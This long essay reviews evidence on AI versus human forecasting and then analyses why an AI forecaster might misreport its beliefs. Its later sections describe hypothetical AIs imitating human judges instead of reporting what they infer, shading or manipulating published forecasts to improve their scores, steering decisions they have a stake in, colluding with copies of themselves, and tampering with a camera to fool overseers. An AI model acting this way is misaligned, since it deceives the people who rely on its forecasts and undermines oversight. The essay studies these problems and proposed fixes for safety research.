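Anyone can enter the Cup, so its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, whereas FutureEval's professionals were chosen for their records. The Cup ranks individuals on about fifty questions, and with hundreds of entrants the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. It also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours an AI that can reread the news on every question every day. FutureEval scores only one forecast from each side, when the question closes. Robert de Neufville, who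 works with one of the competing companies, wrote in Telling the Future that the Cup's results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competition.

FutureEval is therefore better evidence than the Cup of how the best machines compare with the best people, and it shows something close to a tie. The Cup is better evidence of how little time and money this level of skill now takes. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in what he estimates was under 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data, and it beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

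### Whether the machines add anything to the price

Good Judgment also complains about models copying market prices. GPT-4.5, an early model, gave forecasts on ForecastBench that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Such a model may be doing little more than repeating those prices, in which case its accuracy comes from the people who trade in the market.

Dominus tested whether each entry with at least 50 resolved market questions did better or worse than the market. There were 527 such entries, counting the superforecasters as one. Dominus resampled each entry's own questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score varied. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the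 superforecasters (p = 0.017). But about 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true edge could have been zero, and luck alone would produce about two apparent winners among 90 such entries.

The post probably overcounts when it says that these 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given. The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, but the forecasters were given a less accurate price from ten days earlier. A forecaster that copied the earlier price exactly would score 0.0076 on average, and over thousands of questions the test could count that small shortfall as significant. A rougher comparison in the same post does use the earlier price, and it still shows that most entries did not improve on what they were given. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copier would have.

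Dominus also argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be exempt from the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose records were established before they saw any of the questions, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of this leaderboard, on mostly the same questions. One respondent to an earlier survey by the institute had warned that if enough systems took the test, one would eventually pass by chance.

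Even so, Cassi's result is encouraging for AI. Its edge would be about 0.030 instead of 0.022 if it were measured against the price forecasters saw. Testing Cassi on new questions will show whether the edge lasts.

It is harder to say which systems copied the market price. In some of the leading entries, 41% to 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. But half of all the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, and on those a good forecaster would give a similar number without looking at the market. The outside teams also don't publish what they showed their models. A system may have used the price in its instructions, looked up a newer one, or reached the same number from the news.

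ForecastBench's own models give cleaner evidence, because the organisers run them on the same questions with and without the price. These models lack the research tools of the leading entries. They scored 51.5 on the index without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price, so on average their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

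People used the market price too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The price is readily available evidence, so a forecaster who wants to be accurate has good reason to use it. An AI that ignored it to stay independent of human opinion would be putting independence before accuracy. It would count against an AI if it agreed with the market despite having good evidence that the market was wrong.

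Good Judgment says an AI tested by the Financial Times on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 only matched the market. The AI's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut, the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but one correct forecast of 100% proves little. It improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 compared with a forecast of 92%, and under the log score it would have received an infinite penalty if the bank had held rates.

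Other evidence on beating the market is mixed. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) describes a study at Trinity College Dublin that scored people and language-model agents against the betting odds on football matches. Partway through the tournament, the AIs averaged −158 points and the people −725, so the AIs beat the people but both trailed the odds. The Hindustan Times, however, reports trading profits. FutureSearch's AI had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its forecasts differed from the market's, and one of the developers behind another forecasting company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The FutureSearch gain is modest and covers only about three months, while the Preseen developer's return is the sixth-best in the exchange's history and so far from typical.

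This kind of trading will also make the question harder to answer. As more AIs bet on these markets, the price becomes partly a machine forecast, so a model that copies it will no longer be borrowing only from people.

### What dataset questions add

Some AI systems outrank superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no market forecast to copy. This is the benchmark's best evidence that AI systems can match people without relying on a human answer.

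The questions suit language models, however. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that answering them means looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which the models do quickly and tirelessly. A decent forecast of whether a government statistic will rise next month is the share of past months in which it rose. This is close to the work at which formulas had matched or beaten clinicians for decades, and a win here is weaker evidence about forecasting one-off events such as a ceasefire. The questions generally offer no existing forecast to copy, but share prices are a partial exception, since today's price already reflects the market's view of a company's future.

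The institute values market questions because they more often need judgement about new situations. Good Judgment replies that many of them don't. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with a sports database or a temperature series can make a good start on either. So ForecastBench has fewer questions where machines would most need human-style judgement than its division into two halves suggests, and machines can use the market price to help answer the market half.

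In FutureEval, bots scored within a fraction of a point of professional forecasters without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The questions cover the same range as Metaculus's main site, from elections to aircraft deliveries. The bots can still search the web, and some of what they find there will be other people's predictions.

### Mistakes that look human

Even an AI that is never shown a market price might borrow its way of thinking from people. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the human advice to remember that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for these questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring round resolved as "no".

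Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested how AI agents forecast without such advice. All five researchers work for FutureSearch, which has a product to sell, but the study is mostly about failures. They took 1,417 questions from October 2025 and stored about 10,000 web pages for each, so that agents could research the questions as if the outcomes were still unknown. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. The researchers also built a stronger system that combined several agents and applied corrections. It scored 0.119 on nearly the same set of questions.

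Experienced human forecasters then read the reasoning behind 130 of the best agent's worst forecasts. They found a serious error of judgement in 24, and several of these would be familiar to anyone who has studied people:

- The agent showed that an extreme version of an event was unlikely, and then marked down a milder version as well.
- It kept to a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it.
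- It worked out a very good forecast and then retreated to a more cautious number.

The retreat is a lot like anchoring. A person who anchors can save effort by stopping early, but the agent had already done the work and then discarded part of it.

It also took people at their word too readily. One question asked whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers would call a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent put the probability of a strike at 72%. The stronger system put it at 30%, because talks had already made progress on five of seven demands and the union usually gave the government a few weeks of grace after suspending a warning strike. The two sides signed an agreement in December. Kahneman had expected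 a robot to be less influenced by stories than people are, but the agent seems to have given a dramatic quotation more weight than the union's past behaviour.

The agents' calibration also resembled that of people on Metaculus and prediction markets. In both cases, events happened less often than the forecasts implied. The models didn't necessarily learn this bias from people. People write questions about things that might happen, most of which don't, so any forecaster who takes the questions at face value will give probabilities that are too high.

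The same caution applies to the list of errors. The experts chose from the agent's worst forecasts, so their count says little about how often it makes such mistakes across all 1,417 questions. And they read explanations, which may not be what produced the number. A direct test for anchoring would put an irrelevant figure in the prompt and see whether the forecast moved. What the study does show is that a very capable model, given no advice about forecasting, can still go wrong in ways that careful people have learned to avoid. The stronger system differed most in how often it stressed the ways in which its own forecast might turn out wrong. That was among the three most prominent features of its reasoning in 38% of cases, against 10% for the best single agent. (Another language model did the ranking, and the stronger system's fixed format may have encouraged such passages.)

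Advice from people doesn't always help. A longer prompt with forecasting tips left the Claude agent's score at 0.131, but it improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.129. Gemini was working from research it hadn't gathered itself.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Nearly all of these results come from questions about whether something will happen within a few months. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts instead. A government considering sanctions, for example, wants to know how likely a ceasefire is with and without them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that they seemed not to fully grasp the idea. The researchers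 expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still behind top superforecasters in late 2026. Cassi disagrees. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, though those sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead the government. Suppose the government imposes sanctions mainly in wars where a ceasefire is already unlikely. Ceasefires can then be rarer after sanctions, even if sanctions help. The government wants a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the sanctions themselves would make. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because each war happens only once.

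One approach is to forecast every combination of the circumstances that matter, then compare cases that differ only in the sanctions. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI could cover them all for somewhat more money. People expect machines to be good at this kind of explicit analysis, and at least one company does something like it. The approach depends on someone listing the right circumstances, and no study has yet shown how well it works. The institute is testing it in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on to see the true effect of the change. Skill at predicting these effects may not carry over to real governments.

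There is little evidence on how well either AI or people answer long-range questions. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but it doesn't show how well superforecasters predict events years ahead.

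### Forecasts of AI progress

According to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

Forecasts about ForecastBench itself are another example. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI reached parity that July. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many of the respondents thought the milestone would mean little, because the baseline was old and so many of the questions were data-heavy.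 They may have been right, but those were also reasons to expect the milestone soon, and most of them still seem to have predicted it too late.

Perhaps these errors all come from one mistake. Suppose forecasters give each of ten AI milestones a 5% chance, and all ten happen. If the milestones were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten depended only on whether progress was faster than expected, and that had a 5% chance, it would be 1 in 20. Some experts think the errors are linked in this way and expect them to even out. This is a fair defence of a single year's forecasts, but a weaker one for several years in a row, because forecasters who saw that they had been too low one year could have raised their forecasts the next.

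The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. In most fields, adjusting a base rate slightly works better than reasoning from a big idea, but the reverse has been true in AI. The big idea is roughly that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

The people with the best judgement made the same mistake as the AI forecasters, so this does not show that judgement beats calculation. A forecast from a trend is also as explicit as one from a base rate. Suppose the best AI scores on a test over the past five years were 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, and the question is whether next year's score will pass 50%. A forecaster who counts the past years in which the score passed 50% finds none in five and gives a low probability. One who notices the doubling expects 64% and gives a high probability.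 Both do arithmetic on the same five scores, but the second has a better model of how the scores change.

Forecasters still need judgement to choose between the models. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, and five numbers don't show when progress will begin to slow. A person who backed the trend in AI may have understood something about it, or may back every exciting trend and have been right this time. Her record in other fields would help show which. The same test applies to an analyst who departs from a base rate, and it could apply to an AI too.

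Present AI forecasters don't seem to do this kind of reasoning well. The institute's researchers told Alexander that if someone asks a model to assume very fast AI progress is coming, it just raises all its estimates on questions about AI, without working out what would follow. In the example with the test scores, it would go from a low number to a high one without accounting for the doubling. Liptay and colleagues found a few forecasts about politics and business that kept to a base rate after things had changed, which may be the same weakness.

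Simple trends have so far predicted AI forecasting performance better than the experts' medians. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected from its own leaderboard that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. The experts were asked about a different contest, but with the gap on Metaculus down to 0.26 points by that summer, the projection looks more accurate than the experts' median of 2030. If progress slows, though, forecasters who rely on the trend will start to overestimate AI performance, and those who kept to base rates will do better again.

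## Why a system may report something other than its best estimate

Forecasting contests score the probabilities that AI systems submit, so they can't show whether a system had a better estimate than the one it gave. The fifth premise is that the system reports what it believes, which can be false even if its beliefs are accurate. The system may have learned to answer as its human judges would. Its forecast may change the event, so that an inaccurate report gets the best score. Or the system may have preferences about what people do after they read the forecast.

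### Answering as the judge would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search procedure then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good. To predict those videos correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

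The developers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to check, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly and earn the same reward. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. When the video shows a convincing fake, the simulator answers yes, as a person would, while the translator answers no.

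Suppose a ceasefire agreement obliges both sides to withdraw their artillery, and human monitors check this with roadside cameras. An AI has the camera footage as well as satellite images and records of fuel deliveries, and it infers that one side has hidden its guns in a forest. If the AI learned to answer as the monitors would, it will still report that the withdrawal is complete. That rule fitted its training as well as the rule of reporting its own best estimate, and it learned the wrong one. This differs from sycophancy, in which a model flatters people.

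Mistakes by the monitors make this worse. If they wrongly certified 3 of the 100 withdrawals in the training data, a reporter that always gave the true answer would match 97 of their labels, while one that imitated them could match all 100, so training would favour the imitator.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of getting better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case herself, since she knows what she did. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But one that imitates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, could still get them right. It would fail only when the AI used a trick no person would think of, which is the case the developers were worried about.

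Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it names what the system thinks most likely, and they prove two results about systems that do as well as possible in training:

- If the judge makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every such system imitates the judge.
- If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or an imitator.

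The second result shows only that training may produce an imitator, not how likely this is. It also assumes that training does not favour one system over another when both behave equally well. Developers might avoid this result by looking inside the model and basing rewards on what they find there, or by using a training method that happens to favour honest reporters. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers try the first approach.

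Finding a reward that favours honesty has been difficult. An honest reporter gives different answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, while an imitator gives the same answer for both, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

Outcome-based training avoids much of this problem. If a model correctly estimates that a certain kind of ceasefire has a 10% chance, while human judges would say 40%, a proper scoring rule will, over many questions, favour reporting the model's own estimate. But the questions must include some on which the model and people disagree, or reporting the human estimate will score just as well.

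Scoring by outcomes can't distinguish a system that reports its best estimate from one that doesn't if nobody ever learns the answer. For example, a question about guns hidden in a forest never resolves if no inspector goes there. In other cases the recorded answer is wrong, and predicting the record scores better than predicting the truth. The record is almost always right about whether two governments signed a public agreement, but it may often be wrong about whether either side secretly broke it. Scoring by outcomes therefore rewards a system for imitating the public record instead of a judge. The record is a much better guide to the truth than a judge on most questions in forecasting contests, but a poor guide on matters that somebody is trying to hide.

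### When the forecast changes the event

The proof that honest reports get the best expected score assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work takes it for granted. The assumption is reasonable for the weather but often false for markets and politics. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives the example of the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options. In 2003, MacKenzie and Millo argued that the model became accurate partly because traders used it.

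Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a ceasefire, and negotiators on both sides read it. A hopeful forecast makes them readier to compromise and a gloomy one makes them dig in. If the AI publishes a probability of p, the probability of a ceasefire becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Only one forecast is true once people have read it. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, so if the AI says 50%, the probability really is 50%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

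(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)²

| Published forecast | Probability of a ceasefire afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 30% | 38% | 0.242 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score of any forecast the AI could publish. An AI that maximised its expected score would publish 0% or 100% and be wrong by 20 percentage points. Extreme forecasts make the event more predictable, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it. Both forecasts have the same expected score, but a ceasefire would be four times as likely if the AI published 100% as it would be if the AI published 0%.

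The AI would be just as wrong to aim for calibration alone, although its record would look better. It could give every ceasefire a 50% chance, and half of them would happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that, quite generally, a forecaster can meet a demanding standard of calibration while getting the worst possible score.

That is a mistake only in terms of the score. The 50% would serve readers better, because it is correct once they have read it.

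The log score has the same fault in a milder form. It rules out reports of 0% and 100%, which risk an infinite penalty, but the best-scoring reports in this example are about 17% and 83%. The true probabilities are about 30% and 70%, respectively, when the system makes those reports.

A scoring rule can reward misreporting even when the forecast has much less influence on the outcome. Suppose the fixed point is 30% and each percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by only 0.2 points. The AI then gets its best expected Brier score by publishing about 23%, when the true probability is about 29%. The forecast is too low, but it scores better because publishing it makes a ceasefire slightly less likely and so easier to predict.

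### What theory says about such forecasts

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, which they called "performative prediction". They call a prediction performatively optimal if it gets the best score once its influence is taken into account. They call it performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the world that results from making it. In the newspaper example, 0% and 100% are optimal and 50% is stable.

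In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better scoring rule could make the honest report optimal. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found situations where there is exactly one honest report and it isn't optimal. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the optimal report is almost never honest, except perhaps when it is 0% or 100%.

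They also proved limits on the error. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the optimal report can differ from the resulting probability by at most half of the forecast's influence. If each point in the forecast moves the probability by 0.2 points, the error can't exceed 10 points, and in some situations it reaches that limit. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. These worlds are invented, so the figures show that large errors are possible but not how large they would be in politics.

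For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a specially designed score can make the optimal report arbitrarily close to honest if the forecast's influence has a known limit. No proper score can do this when there are three or more outcomes. The scores that work for yes-or-no questions all make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on one might forecast very carefully near 67% and carelessly near 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that does deter it in a model with yes-or-no events.

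Another solution is to change how the AI learns instead of how it is scored. Suppose the newspaper's AI publishes 90%, which makes the true probability 74%. Its developers treat that 74% as fixed and retrain the AI to match it. Publishing 74% then makes the probability about 64%, and publishing 64% makes it about 59%. The forecasts keep approaching 50% because each round of retraining fits the AI to the current probability without rewarding it for changing that probability. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining leads to stable predictions under suitable conditions. Large prediction markets have a similar property, since a trader with little influence on the price gains almost nothing by trying to make events more predictable.

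Reinforcement learning on published forecasts rewards a good score equally whether the AI predicted the event accurately or its forecast changed the event. A developer who trains an AI on live forecasts that many people read could therefore unintentionally teach it to manipulate events, and the manipulation would improve its average score.

### When there are several honest forecasts, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If depositors read that a run is likely, they withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be true once published.

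The AI can't use accuracy alone to decide which of these forecasts to publish. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have equally good expected Brier scores, both better than 60%, because they make the outcome easier to predict, although one means the bank is likely to survive and the other that it is likely to fail. Retraining doesn't choose between them on the merits either, because the result depends on the AI's starting forecast. Under the formula in the example, an AI that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. Someone has to make a value judgement about which honest forecast would be better for people.

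Sometimes an AI also has no honest forecast to publish, because publishing any forecast would change the probability and make the forecast wrong. Suppose a mediator flies in whenever a published forecast puts the chance that a truce will collapse above 50%. The chance is 80% without him and 10% with him. Any forecast above 50% therefore lowers the true chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast can be accurate, however much the AI knows. This happens only because the mediator's response is abrupt. If the probability changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be accurate.

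### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a simple way to remove the incentive to influence events. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how this works:

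1. The oracle gives its forecast.
2. A separate mechanism occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, for instance in one case out of twenty, chosen at random.
3. If the forecast stays hidden, the developers wait for the outcome and score it.
4. If people read the forecast, it earns no score, whatever happens.

The oracle can earn reward only when its forecast had no influence, so a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram that has no path to the oracle's reward from the world where people read its answer.

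The answer describes what would happen if it were not published, so it may be inaccurate for the people who read it. Suppose a ceasefire has a 35% chance if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle reports 35%, but by the formula above, publishing that figure raises the chance to 41%. A reader who wants to know what will happen has to allow for the difference.

Somebody who wants a warning often prefers the oracle's answer. The mediator needs to know that the truce has an 80% chance of collapsing if nobody reacts. If he reacts and the truce holds, an ordinary score penalises the oracle for a useful warning, while this scheme leaves the case unscored. The drawback is that the scheme hides the answer in one case out of twenty, so he gets no warning in those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning.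 Nobody misses a warning, but the result then depends on how well that imagined world matches the real one.

Hiding one forecast may also achieve little if many similar AIs are answering the same question. Negotiators who can't read this newspaper's forecast may read almost the same number somewhere else. The other forecasts would then still influence events in the "unread" case, so a system that expected its copies to answer as it does could still have a reason to manipulate events.

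Much current training already has the main advantage of this scheme, which is that a model cannot improve its score by influencing the outcome. When Turtel's team trained a model on the question about Russia and Ukraine, the model made its forecasts from old news after the deadline, so nobody could have acted on them before the outcome. AlphaBet's training on archived events has the same advantage. Developers lose this protection if they start to train on live forecasts that people use.

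### When the forecaster has a stake in the decision

In the examples so far, the AI cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also care what people decide. In its example, a mayor has to choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

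Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%, and the kickback is $5. She deducts $100 times the squared error from the forecaster's fee. He believes the chance of rain is 40%. If he reports just over 50%, his expected deduction rises from $24 to $25, because a 10-point exaggeration costs $100 × 0.1² = $1. He also gets the $5 kickback, so lying leaves him $4 better off.

If he believed that the chance was only 10%, he would have to exaggerate by 40 points. That would cost him $16, so he would tell the truth. He lies whenever his belief is between about 28% and 50%. Raising the deduction a hundredfold would narrow this range to between about 48% and 50%, but no finite deduction would eliminate it. Under the Brier score, the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. With the original deduction, exaggerating by one point costs him only one cent, and close to the mayor's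 threshold one point is enough to change her decision.

Boutilier proposes cancelling the forecaster's stake with compensation. The mayor could pay him an extra $5 whenever she uses the park, so he no longer cares where she holds the ceremony. This works only if she knows how much he stands to gain. If his stake could be anywhere from $3 to $7 and she pays $5, a stake of up to $2 remains, and he might still misreport whenever his belief is within about 14 percentage points of her threshold. For such cases, Boutilier proves limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker can lose.

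An AI would be harder to compensate, because its developers would have to know what it wants and how much of its score it would give up for that. They could ask, but an AI that misreports forecasts to influence a decision would have much the same reason to misreport its goals. An AI could also want an outcome that most people want. If it wanted the peace talks to succeed, and hopeful forecasts made the negotiators more willing to compromise, it would have a reason to exaggerate the chance of a ceasefire even if it had no selfish interests.

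These mathematical results show when a forecaster would gain by shading its forecasts, but not how often language models do it. Researchers could adapt the MASK benchmark's test for lying to measure this. They could first tell a model that a government will send aid only if the model's forecast of famine is above 50%, then ask for the same forecast with no decision attached. If the answers bunched just above 50% in the first case but not in the second, the decision would be affecting what the model reports. Researchers would need to ask many questions, because a model's answers also vary for other reasons.

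### What a reward for good advice can guarantee

Another problem arises when people follow an AI's advice and see only the outcome of the option they chose. Suppose a government asks an AI whether to send a mediator to a war. The AI estimates that a ceasefire has a 50% chance with a mediator and a 2% chance without one. The government will follow the AI's recommendation, then assess the AI's forecast for that option with the Brier score, where lower is better. The AI's expected score is 0.25 if it recommends the mediator and about 0.02 if it recommends doing nothing. An AI aiming for the best score would therefore advise the government to let the war go on, because continued war is easier to predict.

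Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out which rewards avoid this. They assume that the government always follows the recommendation and that the expert has no other stake in the result. A reward can then strictly encourage the expert to recommend the option with the highest expected value for the government and to state that value accurately. A reward that also encourages accuracy about anything else will sometimes lead the expert to recommend a worse option.

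All rewards that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the government's success. In the ceasefire example, a share could pay $1 if a ceasefire follows and nothing if it doesn't. The government sells the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents, and so on. If the AI recommends the mediator, it values each share at 50 cents, so it buys until the price reaches 50 cents and expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommends doing nothing, each share is worth 2 cents and its expected profit is 1 cent. It therefore recommends the mediator, and the government can infer from the price at which it stops buying that it puts the chance of a ceasefire at 50%.

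The expected value reveals the whole forecast here because there are only two outcomes, but it wouldn't with three. Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to the government, a truce that later collapses is worth 40, and no agreement is worth nothing. A 30% chance of peace with a 25% chance of a truce has an expected value of 40, and so does a 10% chance of peace with a 75% chance of a truce. The government would want to know which to prepare for, but it can't reward the AI for reporting which forecast it holds without giving it a reason to recommend the wrong option in some other case.

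Shares also give the AI an interest in the outcome, which is an advantage if it can only give advice. If it can act in other ways, it has a reason to bring about a ceasefire by methods the government would never approve of.

The government could learn more by not always following the advice. Under a scheme that Chen, Kash and colleagues developed, it might follow the recommendation 99% of the time and do the opposite 1% of the time. It then divides each score by the probability of the choice it made, so a forecast for the rarely chosen option counts a hundred times as much. On average, this gives both forecasts equal weight, and the AI does best by being honest about both options. But about one war in a hundred would go without a mediator for the sake of the scoring, and a government that has just read that a mediator would help may not be willing to withhold one.

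*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) examines another possibility, which is to make forecasters compete for rewards so that one gains exactly what the others lose. If two AIs both know that continued war is easy to predict, neither gains an advantage over the other by steering the government towards it. When the government judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives, it chooses the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster could gain by changing its own report. The result wouldn't hold if the forecasters colluded, which may be easier for two copies of one model than for rival consultants.

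None of this is necessary when the decision doesn't affect the event. The mayor's choice of where to hold her ceremony doesn't change whether it rains, so she can check the forecast whichever place she chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that one can then score a recommendation directly, by how good the recommended act would have been given what happened, even if nobody followed it.

### A predictor without goals

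An AI that had no goals would have no stake in decisions and no reason to influence events to improve its score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, which would help people understand and predict the world without acting as an agent in it. Their methods include fixing a training objective that doesn't depend on the AI's interactions with the real world and restricting the AI to counterfactual questions, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. They present these methods as reducing, but not eliminating, the risk that agency emerges or that the AI influences the world in subtler ways.

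The proposal does less about systems that answer as a judge would. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to Scientist AI as well, because a system can learn the wrong rule for answering questions without having goals. For example, a program with no goals still gives the wrong answer about the hidden artillery if it predicts what the monitors would say. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the theorem covers only training that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, and that a design built around honest prediction might favour the right one. That is possible, but someone would have to show it for a particular design, and good behaviour on questions that people can check would not be enough evidence.

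A second objection is that people can turn a predictor into something like an agent by attaching it to a search procedure, as with the AI in the diamond vault. Its predictor only predicts what the camera will show, but the whole system may tamper with the camera because the search picks whatever plan produces a good-looking video. An honest predictor would make this safer, since people could ask it about tampering before they approved a plan. The system's safety would then depend on getting honest answers about things people can't check.

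An AI without goals would have no reason of its own to look for evidence, which could make it a poor forecaster, but developers can train a habit of searching without giving it a goal in the world. Searching an archive of old news, as AlphaBet did, can't change the events in it. Questions that need new evidence pose a greater difficulty, because a system that runs experiments or interviews negotiators affects the world while it learns. If its reward depends on how accurate it is afterwards, it may again gain by making the world easier to predict.

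Developers might not choose even a successful design. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI that searches for plans too complicated for people to follow could be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build it despite the risks. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could help with this problem too, as a research tool for building more capable AI safely. They consider that task particularly dangerous to give to agents.
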